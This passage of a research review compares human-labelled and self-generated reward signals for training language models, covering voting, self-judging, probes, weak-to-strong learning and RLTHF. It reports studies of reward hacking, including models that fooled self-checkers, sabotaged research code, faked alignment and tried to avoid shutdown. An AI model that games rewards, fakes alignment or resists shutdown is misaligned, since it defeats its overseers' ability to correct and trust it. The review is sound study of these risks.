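They also tested the theory by corrupting true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random weakened the update but left its direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by length, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed the direction.

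This is good evidence that a high error rate alone need not ruin training, but the comparison covers only problems where some sampled answers were right and some wrong, which were 164 of the 256 in the main batch. It leaves out problems where the sampled answers differ but are all wrong. On those, true labels give no signal, while voting still rewards the most common mistake. The comparison also measures agreement only between single updates, and small differences in direction can build up over a whole run. The model trained on true answers still ended ahead.

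Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, where many votes are wrong in the same way. A tendency to flatter is likely to cause the same problem. A policy that overrates one weak poem will probably overrate the next, so a larger batch would reinforce the error instead of cancelling it.

### Combined rewards and selective updates

Another remedy is to combine rewards with different weaknesses. A policy can raise its self-certainty by using short templates, or its agreement by giving the same result every time, but exploiting both rewards at once is harder. Joarder and colleagues put the two rewards on the same scale and weighted them equally. They also penalised changes to the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, and measured what each part added on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

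| Reward | Accuracy on school mathematics | Answers late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Peaks by about step 60, then falls to zero | Templates of about 100 tokens |
| Agreement | 75.0% at step 60, then from 71.8% to 0.0% between steps 120 and 140 | Long, with one dominant result |
| Both | 65% to 73% until step 200, then from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260 | Short templates |
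| Both, with the added penalty | 89% of its peak at step 340 | 1,000 to 1,300 tokens |

Combining the rewards delayed collapse by about 100 steps, and the added penalty prevented it through the end of the run. It also worked on three other models, which kept at least 95% of their peak accuracy. However, Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Their longest runs covered about 43,000 prompts, counting repeats, whereas He and colleagues' most stable setup collapsed after about 68,000. The results therefore show a long delay, but a longer run might still fail.

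Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the only source of reward but used it more selectively. Because a few very confident passages can offset uncertain ones in an average, the researchers sorted each answer's tokens from most to least certain and compared answers at several points in that ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem. The method excludes answers that are too short, which blocks the easiest way for the model to settle on a template, and skips problems where every answer gets the same reward.

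On three models, the final version trained this way beat the best version trained on plain self-certainty by 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points, averaged over 12 mathematics and science tests. The comparison favoured the older method, because Lu and colleagues used true answers to choose its best version. But Qwen3-1.7B still showed some decline under the new method. Its average accuracy fell from a peak of 46.6% to 45.3% at the end of training, and its accuracy on school mathematics finished at 83.6%, below the 88.1% it had before training. The reward still measures only confidence, so an answer that is wrong but confident throughout can receive a high reward.

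### When the judge is a copy of the policy

A model that judges answers against criteria can, in principle, reject an answer even when the policy is sure of it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote solutions and was then prompted to check them, and its verdicts became the reward.

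Rewarding the policy with the checker's verdicts worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy found solutions that fooled the checker. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles the policy really solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version was less reliable and succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

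Self-checking therefore still worked after an early round of gaming, but the task was chosen because its answers are easy to check. Deciding whether an answer is honest may be no easier than giving an honest answer. If the policy has learned a common misconception, a copy of it used to check the answer probably has the same misconception.

Shared errors of this kind can make a judge almost useless. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are false, and a judge approves all the true ones. If the judge misses one false answer in five, about 5% of the approved answers are false. If it shares most of the policy's mistaken beliefs and misses four in five, about 17% are false, compared with 20% without a judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues more generally that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence. Experiments by Wilson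 and colleagues support this for mathematics. A learned reward model that favoured certain kinds of answer produced updates that matched those from true labels less closely than the updates from majority voting did.

A copy of the policy may also favour the policy's own style, because the same training shaped both. The closest measurement here comes from *Judging the Judges*, where most model judges favoured formatted answers much more than people did. People chose them 57% of the time. Training would magnify that difference. If a judge picks the formatted version 80% of the time, a reward model trained on its labels learns to score that version 1.39 higher than the unformatted one, compared with 0.28 higher for human labels. Starting from an even split and with β at 0.5, the ideal policy would format its answers 94% of the time with the judge's labels and 64% with human ones. Formatting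 is a common style, though, so this bias does not show that a judge recognises or prefers its own text.

The effect of such a bias can grow when the policy and judge train together over several rounds. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are flattering and the judge scores flattering answers half a point too high. With β at 1, and each round starting from the previous round's policy, the share of flattering answers rises to 41%, then 54%, then 66%. These figures assume that the judge's bias stays the same. The share rises faster if training on flattering answers also increases that bias.

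In the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the policy drifted somewhat, but the judge did not clearly get worse. Over two rounds, the policy's answers more than doubled in length, while the judge's agreement with human rankings rose slightly. Those rankings came from an existing set of answers, so this comparison did not test whether the judge was becoming too generous towards the policy's new, longer ones. In the medical experiment by Ye and colleagues, a judge that changed with the policy gave better results than a frozen copy, as assessed by a separate model. Neither experiment tested honesty or harmlessness, and two rounds are too few to rule out a slow drift.

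Rewards drawn from activations carry a similar risk, because training against a probe can teach a policy to evade it instead of being honest.

### Questions without an answer key

All the collapses described above happened in mathematics or code. The sharpening formula is not specific to those subjects, so it also applies when a policy votes on a question of value with a few fixed options. Voting will reinforce whichever answer the policy usually gives at the start, whether that answer is honest or flattering. The other findings may not carry over to moral questions. These experiments did not measure how many such questions a policy can train on before it collapses, or whether the combined rewards would protect it.

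The greater difficulty is noticing a failure. Researchers had the true answers, so they could see accuracy fall, and they often used those answers to choose the best version of a model too. Values have no answer key, but a developer could still watch for very short answers, repetition or a sudden loss of entropy. These signs would reveal a policy that had collapsed into 100-token templates, but might not reveal one that writes fluent, varied answers of normal length and has become more confident in flattering people.

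Even a successful vote can do harm when people reasonably disagree. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, which a policy should ideally give every time. But suppose people are split 60% to 40% on whether to tell a friend that her poem is weak, and the policy's answers start out split the same way. After three rounds with β at 1, the policy would give the majority's advice 97% of the time. Its reward would be close to the maximum, and users would almost never hear the view that 40% of people hold.

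## Which signal holds up better when the situation changes?

Neither signal holds up better in every new situation. Human labels do better when a value is not obvious from the pretraining text, because they identify the value the developer means. When people judge badly and the model has already learned the answer, self-generated labels do better. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have usually tested one signal at a time, and often on facts or mathematics instead of values.

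Three kinds of change matter here. The prompts may be new while the value stays the same, as when an assistant that learned to give honest feedback on poems has to comment on a business plan. The task may become too hard for people to judge, as when they have to decide whether a summary of a 300-page contract hides a problem. Or users may care about something the training never specified, such as a family's rules about what to tell a grieving child.

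### New prompts and new preferences

Researchers usually measure how well a reward model generalises by its accuracy on preference pairs it did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a reward model one point for each pair where it scores the chosen answer higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. Accuracy is the average across pairs, so guessing gives 50%.

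Reward models lose little accuracy when only the annotators change. InstructGPT's reward models were about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators whose labels they had not been trained on. But those annotators followed the same instructions and judged the same kinds of answers.

Reward models do much worse when the best answer depends on who is asking. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four answers to each prompt in different styles, then wrote new prompts that each suited only one of the four. If the answers explain how vaccines work, for example, a prompt might mention that the reader is seven years old. They also phrased each new prompt in two other ways, because users often express the same preference in different words. The best of 24 leading reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.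 The test covers style, not moral values, and some of these models may have learned from AI labels as well as human ones. The result still suggests that a reward model can learn what people like on average without recognising what a particular person needs.

Users interact with the policy, not the reward model, so the policy's behaviour on new prompts matters more. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning (imitation) with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF generalised better to new inputs, especially those very different from the training data, but it also made the answers much less varied. The formula for the ideal policy predicts this, because it shifts probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones. Less variety is a loss when several answers are acceptable, as with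 advice about a friend's poem.

This experiment compares two training methods rather than two sources of labels, so a policy trained on AI labels with the same reinforcement learning could also generalise better and lose variety.

A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), suggests that imitation does badly partly because of the examples developers choose. Models trained by imitation seem to memorise largely because every training example contains the same instructions. Varying the instructions stopped the models from relying on the exact wording, and adding written reasoning to the examples helped them with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

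*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simplified mathematical model. Imitation and reinforcement learning both produce models that solve problems like those in the training data. Imitation also carries over to a new mix of problems if the training examples use each necessary method often enough. Reinforcement learning explores and learns a more even spread of correct answers, so it depends less on which methods the examples contain.

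Neither paper tested values. If the results carry over to values, a developer who wants a model to stay honest on new prompts should first make sure the training prompts are varied, whatever the source of the labels.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

Human labels become unreliable when a task is beyond the annotators. To study this before models outperform people at most tasks, researchers can let a small model play the part of the person. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model, or student, recovered:

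share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Adding a loss that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

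The results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the task closest to values. No remedy worked in every setting, and on reward modelling the remedies left much of the gap open. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. One possible reason for the difference is that a strong model can already answer many factual questions, so it needs only a hint about the task. Preference labels also reflect the tastes and instructions of particular annotators, which the model may be unable to infer from a weak teacher's mistakes.

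More recent experiments show that a student model that beats its teacher on one dataset may not do so on others. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of preference pairs for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. For each collection, a teacher model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from half of the original labels and then labelled the other half. A student model with 8 billion parameters learned from the teacher's labels. It was then tested, without further training, on the other collections for the same value.

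The table shows three of their results, as the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points.

| Method and student | Training data | Same data set | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone, Qwen3-8B | Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | +0.52 on RAIL |
| SEAM, Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | +9.95 on Anthropic Helpful, +6.25 on UltraFeedback |
| ANCHOR, Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful, +4.69 on UltraFeedback |

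In SEAM, the strong model explains how written principles apply to each pair, and the weak model then picks the label. This method improved the student's results on unfamiliar data but greatly reduced its accuracy on familiar data. Le and colleagues therefore subtract any loss on familiar data from the gain on unfamiliar data. The gain was 9.95 points, but the net score is −5.72.

They suspect that training on one data set shifts the student's activations towards features peculiar to that data. Their own method, ANCHOR, therefore penalises the average squared difference between the student's activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model. It resembles the KL penalty but limits changes inside the model instead of changes to its answers. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the table shows that it did not always make the student better than its teacher.

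The share of the gap recovered can also be misleading. When the strong model was trained on the harmlessness data set PKU-SafeRLHF with the additional confidence loss, it recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, mostly because the gap was tiny. A gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 would give the same figure. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same strong model was 0.39 points less accurate than its teacher.

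Some of these failures may come from disagreement between annotators rather than a failure to generalise. Different annotators labelled the data sets under different instructions, so two groups might label the same pair of answers differently. A reward model that had perfectly learned what one group meant by "helpful" would then still be less accurate on another group's labels.

Self-generated labels can do better than people on a task that people do badly. In the author-gender test by Wen and colleagues, ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 60% for the human annotators, 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o and 80.5% with correct labels. The annotators were right on only 53.8% of the 48 training examples they labelled, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

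People's labels on this task were perfectly consistent but often wrong, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. ICM's labels were accurate because the base model had already learned how men's and women's writing tends to differ, and the difference was prominent enough for the search to find.

### Values the training never specified

ICM failed when the model had no reason to think of the right concept. In Wen and colleagues' test with a user who likes poems about the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, although the model could easily have found the word "sun" if asked to.

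The researchers designed this test to be impossible, so it only establishes a limit. An obvious solution is to tell the model in the prompt what the user cares about. But a clear instruction is not always enough, because something else in the data may be more prominent than the concept in the instruction.

CCS shows why. It tests whether a direction in the activations flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can pass the same test. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability of h and the "No" version a probability of 1 − h. The two parts of the loss are

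consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The total loss is zero whether h records which statements are true or something irrelevant, such as which questions were written on a Tuesday. After correcting a small asymmetry in the original formula, the researchers also proved that for any way of sorting the questions, some probe has the same loss as a given imperfect probe. The proofs do not show that training will find these useless probes, or that a linear probe can represent them all.

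Experiments showed that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find a feature other than the one researchers want. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They tested CCS and two other label-free methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. On the original prompts, the methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

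Real prompts rarely contain such words, so the researchers tried an opinion instead. The prompt now described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen verdict on each review. The methods predicted Alice's verdict rather than what the review said. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, but either way they did not detect the truth.

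In a subtler test, examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying most texts correctly but giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. The other methods mostly remained accurate. The methods also did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally, although this wording should not have mattered.

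A probe trained on the correct labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer. The other methods lacked a way to tell it apart from everything else there.

More demanding consistency rules may not solve this. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Wen and colleagues argue that ICM overcomes the problem by also requiring labels to predict one another. This requirement excludes random words, which don't predict one another, but it may not exclude somebody else's opinions, which often do. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to label the opinions of a country's public or a party's supporters, and it worked well.

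### Harder tests of self-generated labels

Canavan and colleagues tested whether these problems arise with more realistic data. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, the training examples are evenly split between true and false, and every question has an answer. They built data sets without these advantages and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

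The methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which stood in for the more compute-intensive ICM. The researchers also tested a method that uses a few human labels on an easier task. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and hoped it would recognise true statements on other subjects.

#### Prominent features other than truth

In one set of tests, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a line in which the user is unsure but reports that a professor gave the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

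More superficial changes reduced accuracy less. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when one of the solutions had extra exclamation marks and question marks, and within two points when one was in the past or future tense. The researchers suspect that the model detects the professor's opinion more readily than punctuation or tense. If so, the methods are most vulnerable to flattery and deference, which are among the behaviours that developers most want to prevent.

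The political test used statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the model was asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. When it was asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels still matched political leaning better. Only ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions in the activations, produced labels that matched accuracy better.

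A similar test used comments from news sites. The methods were meant to identify sexually explicit comments, but all except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. A different method was the exception in the previous test, so neither is a dependable solution.

#### Unbalanced training data

A developer who wants to detect harmful behaviour will usually have many examples of ordinary behaviour and very few of harm. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5.

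When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods that learned from these sequences without labels scored above 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the probe trained on statements about numbers, because it was not trained on these sequences. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Human labels on a simple and apparently unrelated task were more useful here than the model's own labels, at least for the larger model.

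*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that results were already poor with an even split, partly because features such as answer length were more prominent than safety.

On mathematics, CCS and PCA became much less accurate when every solution in the training data was correct, as the researchers expected. Both methods first subtract the average of the "Yes" versions, and if every "Yes" version is also true, this should remove the information about truth along with the information about the word. When every solution was incorrect, the probes did as well as with balanced data or better, although by the same reasoning their accuracy should have fallen just as much. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it.

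#### Questions without a correct answer

For questions of value, it matters whether a method can tell when there is no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. To test for this pattern, they calculated

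relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, Var is the variance and μ is the average. Suppose the mathematical scores are evenly split between 1 and −1. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%, because the method is as sure about politics as about arithmetic. If it gives every mathematical solution 1 and every political claim −1, the result is 0%, because it has only learned to tell the two subjects apart.

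None of the methods reached 60%, although some were good at ranking correct mathematical solutions above incorrect ones. Some methods separated mathematics from politics, partly because the mixture was artificial, while others treated political claims as ordinary facts. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping eventually marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

Such labels could do a lot of harm as a reward. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give a liberal or a conservative answer, and the labels favour the liberal one with 95% confidence. The reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, between the two answers. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5, the ideal policy gives the liberal answer 99.7% of the time. A label of 50% would have left the policy balanced.

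People can avoid this by marking a claim as having no correct answer. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues included versions of their methods with labels that marked the political claims "indeterminate". Ordinary preference labels usually lack that option, and annotators have political leanings too, so human labels solve the problem only if the developer plans for it.

Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or the methods that fine-tune the model, and they used the smaller Llama model for most of their tests. Truth might be more prominent in newer and larger models. But ICM's good results on helpfulness and moral questions mostly come from the kind of balanced, answerable data that these tests were designed to avoid, so they may be weak evidence of how it would perform in harder cases.

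### Why the failure can go unnoticed

Labels that follow the wrong concept can look as good as correct ones. If the professor in a benchmark is right 90% of the time, a method that just follows the professor will score 90%, and the developer may conclude that it recognises correct answers. If the professor is right only half the time in later use, accuracy falls to 50%, but the labels are still consistent with each other and the model is as confident as before.

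The developer could discover the fall by checking against correct answers, but self-generated labels are most valuable where nobody has those answers. Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure. Their example is a system for detecting AI models that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the system has learned to look for something else, the developer may not find out until a serious violation gets through. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with the difficulties expected in use, but warn that real tasks could bring other difficulties.

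Human labels can leave the same ambiguity, as the reward did in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. But when the training data include cases where two concepts give different answers, a correct human label shows which concept the developer means. In the mathematics test, the professor was wrong half the time, and the self-generated methods had no labels showing that they should ignore him.

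That advantage lasts only while people can judge the cases that separate the two concepts. If annotators also believe the professor, their labels will teach the model the wrong concept. Farquhar and colleagues accept that both approaches have a serious unsolved problem, and they do not claim to know which problem is easier. Methods without labels must identify the right concept among many, while methods with labels need accurate labels even when the model knows more than the annotator.

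### A learned reward that continues without the teacher

Human feedback can keep guiding a model after people stop providing it, if the model has learned to predict what they would have rewarded. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies this in a simulation meant to resemble a child growing up. An agent moves around a small grid and loses 0.045 points whenever it steps forward. A simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching a green square and leaves after 6,000 episodes.

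An ordinary agent learned to reach the square but stopped doing so soon after the caregiver left. Moving forward now had a cost and no benefit, so the agent unlearned the behaviour. A second agent also trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward was

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

where R_e is the cost of moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction of that reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

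The predicted reward also helped in new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that continued to learn from the predicted reward did significantly better than agents that stopped learning, and not significantly worse than agents that learned from the caregiver's real reward. Each result averages ten runs, too few to rule out a modest difference. The researchers' explanation is that a policy has to plan a whole sequence of moves, while the reward network only has to score one action at a time. The network may therefore work in a new situation before the policy does, and can then be used to train the policy.

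The same arrangement failed when the network had learned from only one-twelfth as much data. After the caregiver left, the agent reached the green square less often, even though its internal reward rose. It had found loops in which the network kept predicting reward, a form of reward gaming. Relying on a model's own learned reward is therefore risky if people stop giving feedback too early.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the square. A boulder blocked the second agent's way, so the first had to pick it up and move it. After the caregiver had gone, the first agent kept helping on new grids if it had the predicted reward, but stopped if it didn't.

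The network does the same job as a reward model in RLHF. The simulation therefore supports keeping the reward model and continuing to train the policy when the situation changes, as long as the reward model is good enough. It did not test language models or a reward that the agent had developed without a teacher. Its goal was also much simpler than most values, because a green square looks the same on every grid, while honesty in a medical consultation looks quite different from honesty in a comment on a poem.

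### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

Learning to game one reward can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or coding a simple function. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

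The models went on to game new tasks. They tended to choose graders who knew less, and when they wrote their own reward functions, they made high rewards easy to get. GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways not shown in the examples. It encouraged a user to poison her husband, wrote about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

The examples in that experiment showed gaming directly, so ordinary training might not produce the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its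 developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code, including the code for the experiment.

The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. The training towards good values did not carry over to this new kind of situation, and a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the failure.

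Three remedies worked. One was to stop the model from gaming the reward, and another was to use more varied situations in the safety training. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, probably because cheating with permission does not teach the model to act as a character who breaks rules. Inoculation prompting does not make the cheating itself less common, so a developer still has to fix the reward.

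Neither experiment compares human-labelled with self-generated signals. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples without using a reward, and the cheating in the Anthropic experiment exploited automatic checks on code. The results suggest that gaming either signal could do more harm, because a model that learns to exploit a judge's or an annotator's weakness might also behave worse elsewhere. Neither experiment tested whether learning to flatter an annotator worsens behaviour elsewhere more or less than learning to flatter a copy of the model.

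## How are human and self-generated signals combined?

Human labels are expensive, but a model that labels its own data can make the same mistake thousands of times. Developers can combine human and model labelling by having people supply a small amount of information that a model then applies to a large data set. People might correct the labels that seem most doubtful, measure the model's average error, write the principles the model applies, or report how well its advice worked in practice.

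### Sending doubtful labels to people

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a model label every pair of answers, then look for labels that don't fit the rest. In their main experiments, GPT-4o labels the pairs using a description of the task and a list of criteria. GPT-4o is much stronger than the policy, so these labels are not strictly self-generated, but a developer could run the same procedure on a model's own labels.

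The researchers train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and use it to score the pairs it has just learned from. For each pair they calculate

Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

where y_w is the answer GPT-4o chose and y_l the one it turned down. A large positive Δ means that the reward model agrees with the label. If Δ is close to zero or negative, either the label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels or the reward model found nothing in the pair to judge by. Suppose GPT-4o preferred honest feedback to flattery in nearly every pair about poems but chose flattery in a few. The reward model might learn to score honesty 1.5 points higher, which would give those few labels a Δ of −1.5.

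Xu and colleagues sort the pairs by Δ and trust the labels at the top. They reverse the labels at the very bottom without human review; the reward model's scores contradict these about as strongly as they support the trusted ones. People start labelling from the edge of the reversed group. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels. Each human label appears four times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones.

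By default, humans label 4% of a random quarter of the data in each round, or 1% of the whole. After several rounds, the latest reward model relabels the full data set.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model's answers.

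| Source of labels | HH-RLHF, with GPT-4o | TL;DR, with GPT-4o | TL;DR, with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat the fully human-labelled version while using only 6% of the human labels on HH-RLHF and 7% on TL;DR. At the crowdworker price of $1.30 per pair, this would cut the cost of labelling HH-RLHF from $209,000 to about $12,600. But RLTHF's win rates, as judged by a model, were only about two percentage points higher, and each has a sampling error of about 0.8 points with about 4,000 test prompts.

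The improvement depended on the human labels and on how they were used. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds with GPT-4o mini's labels and no human ones, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels it reached 87.7%. But when they added human labels without repeating them, and kept the doubtful AI labels in the training data, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

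A more serious reservation is that the "human" labels in the experiment had been changed to match a reward model. Xu and colleagues collected no new labels. They trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They wanted to remove annotators' mistakes, and the reversed labels did produce better policies. But the changes probably help explain how RLTHF's final reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF, when two annotators often agree on only about three-quarters of pairs.

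Real annotators would be less consistent, especially on the difficult pairs the method sends them. Xu and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, but they did not test this. The 6–7% figure is therefore best read as what the method can achieve with unusually clean corrections.

RLTHF is also poorly suited to finding a bias that affects most of the labels. If GPT-4o chose flattery in 90% of the poem pairs, the reward model would learn to favour flattery, and the wrong labels would look trustworthy. The correct labels in the other 10% would rank lowest, and the method might reverse them without a person checking. People do check a sample of the trusted labels as a safeguard, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs of HH-RLHF. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a labeller that has misunderstood the task, but it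 could easily miss a bias that affects one kind of question.

### Correcting the average with a random sample

A random sample of human labels can measure a bias that most of the model's labels share. Suppose a model compares a policy's new answers with its old ones on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new answers 70% of the time. People then judge a random 500 of the same pairs. On those 500, the model prefers the new answers 71% of the time and people prefer them 59% of the time. The model overrates the new answers by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 70 − 12, or 58%. In general,

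estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

where f is the model's label (1 if it prefers the new answer, 0 if not), y is the human label, N is the number of pairs the model judged and n is the number that people judged. Statisticians call a recent family of such methods prediction-powered inference.

The correction removes the bias on average, however large it is, but it may not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. The variance of the estimate is roughly Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n, so precision depends mostly on how often people and the model disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs in this example, the standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. The model's 10,000 labels then improve precision only as much as about 120 extra human labels would. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and the bias is half as large, the model's labels are equivalent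 to about 620 extra human labels. At 27%, about as often as two annotators disagree, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than the human labels alone. Giving the model's labels less weight avoids that loss.

A developer can correct a reward model's training in the same way:

corrected loss = AI loss on all pairs + human loss on the sample − AI loss on the sample

Suppose a judge picks flattery over honesty in 85% of pairs, and a human sample shows that people do so in 60%. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would score flattery 1.73 points higher than honesty. The correction reduces the gap to 0.41. With β at 0.5 and an even starting split, the ideal policy would then flatter 69% of the time instead of 97%.

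That policy still flatters too much, because the correction moves the labels towards what people chose, and people preferred flattery too. The correction also fails if the sample doesn't match the data. A policy changes during training, so a bias measured on last month's answers may be out of date. A large error in a small category can also go unnoticed, because the check measures an average.

Human labels from RLTHF cannot also serve as the random sample without adjustment, because people label the pairs where the AI is most likely to be wrong. If the AI is wrong on 60% of those pairs and 20% of all pairs, treating them as typical would make its error rate look three times as high as it is. To use the same labels for both purposes, a developer has to give every pair a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

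### Principles from people, labels from a model

People can also write principles and leave all the labelling to a model, as in Constitutional AI. Wen and colleagues propose doing this with ICM, their method of searching for labels that predict one another. ICM would label which answer in each pair follows a given constitution more closely, and they would then train a model as they did their Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. The instruction for that assistant was a single phrase about being helpful, harmless and honest, and they have not reported a test with a full constitution.

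ICM may have an advantage over using a finished chat model as judge, because earlier annotators have not shaped the base model it uses. On Alpaca, where ICM's labels beat human ones, GPT-4o's labels gave 65.2% accuracy, about the same as human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness. The evidence is weak, because it comes from one data set, and another team's attempt to run ICM on that data went badly.

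Because ICM's labels have to fit together, "honest" is less likely to mean accurate in one case and blunt in the next. But the meaning they share can still be wrong. For example, if the base model associates honest feedback with harshness, ICM could consistently reward insults.

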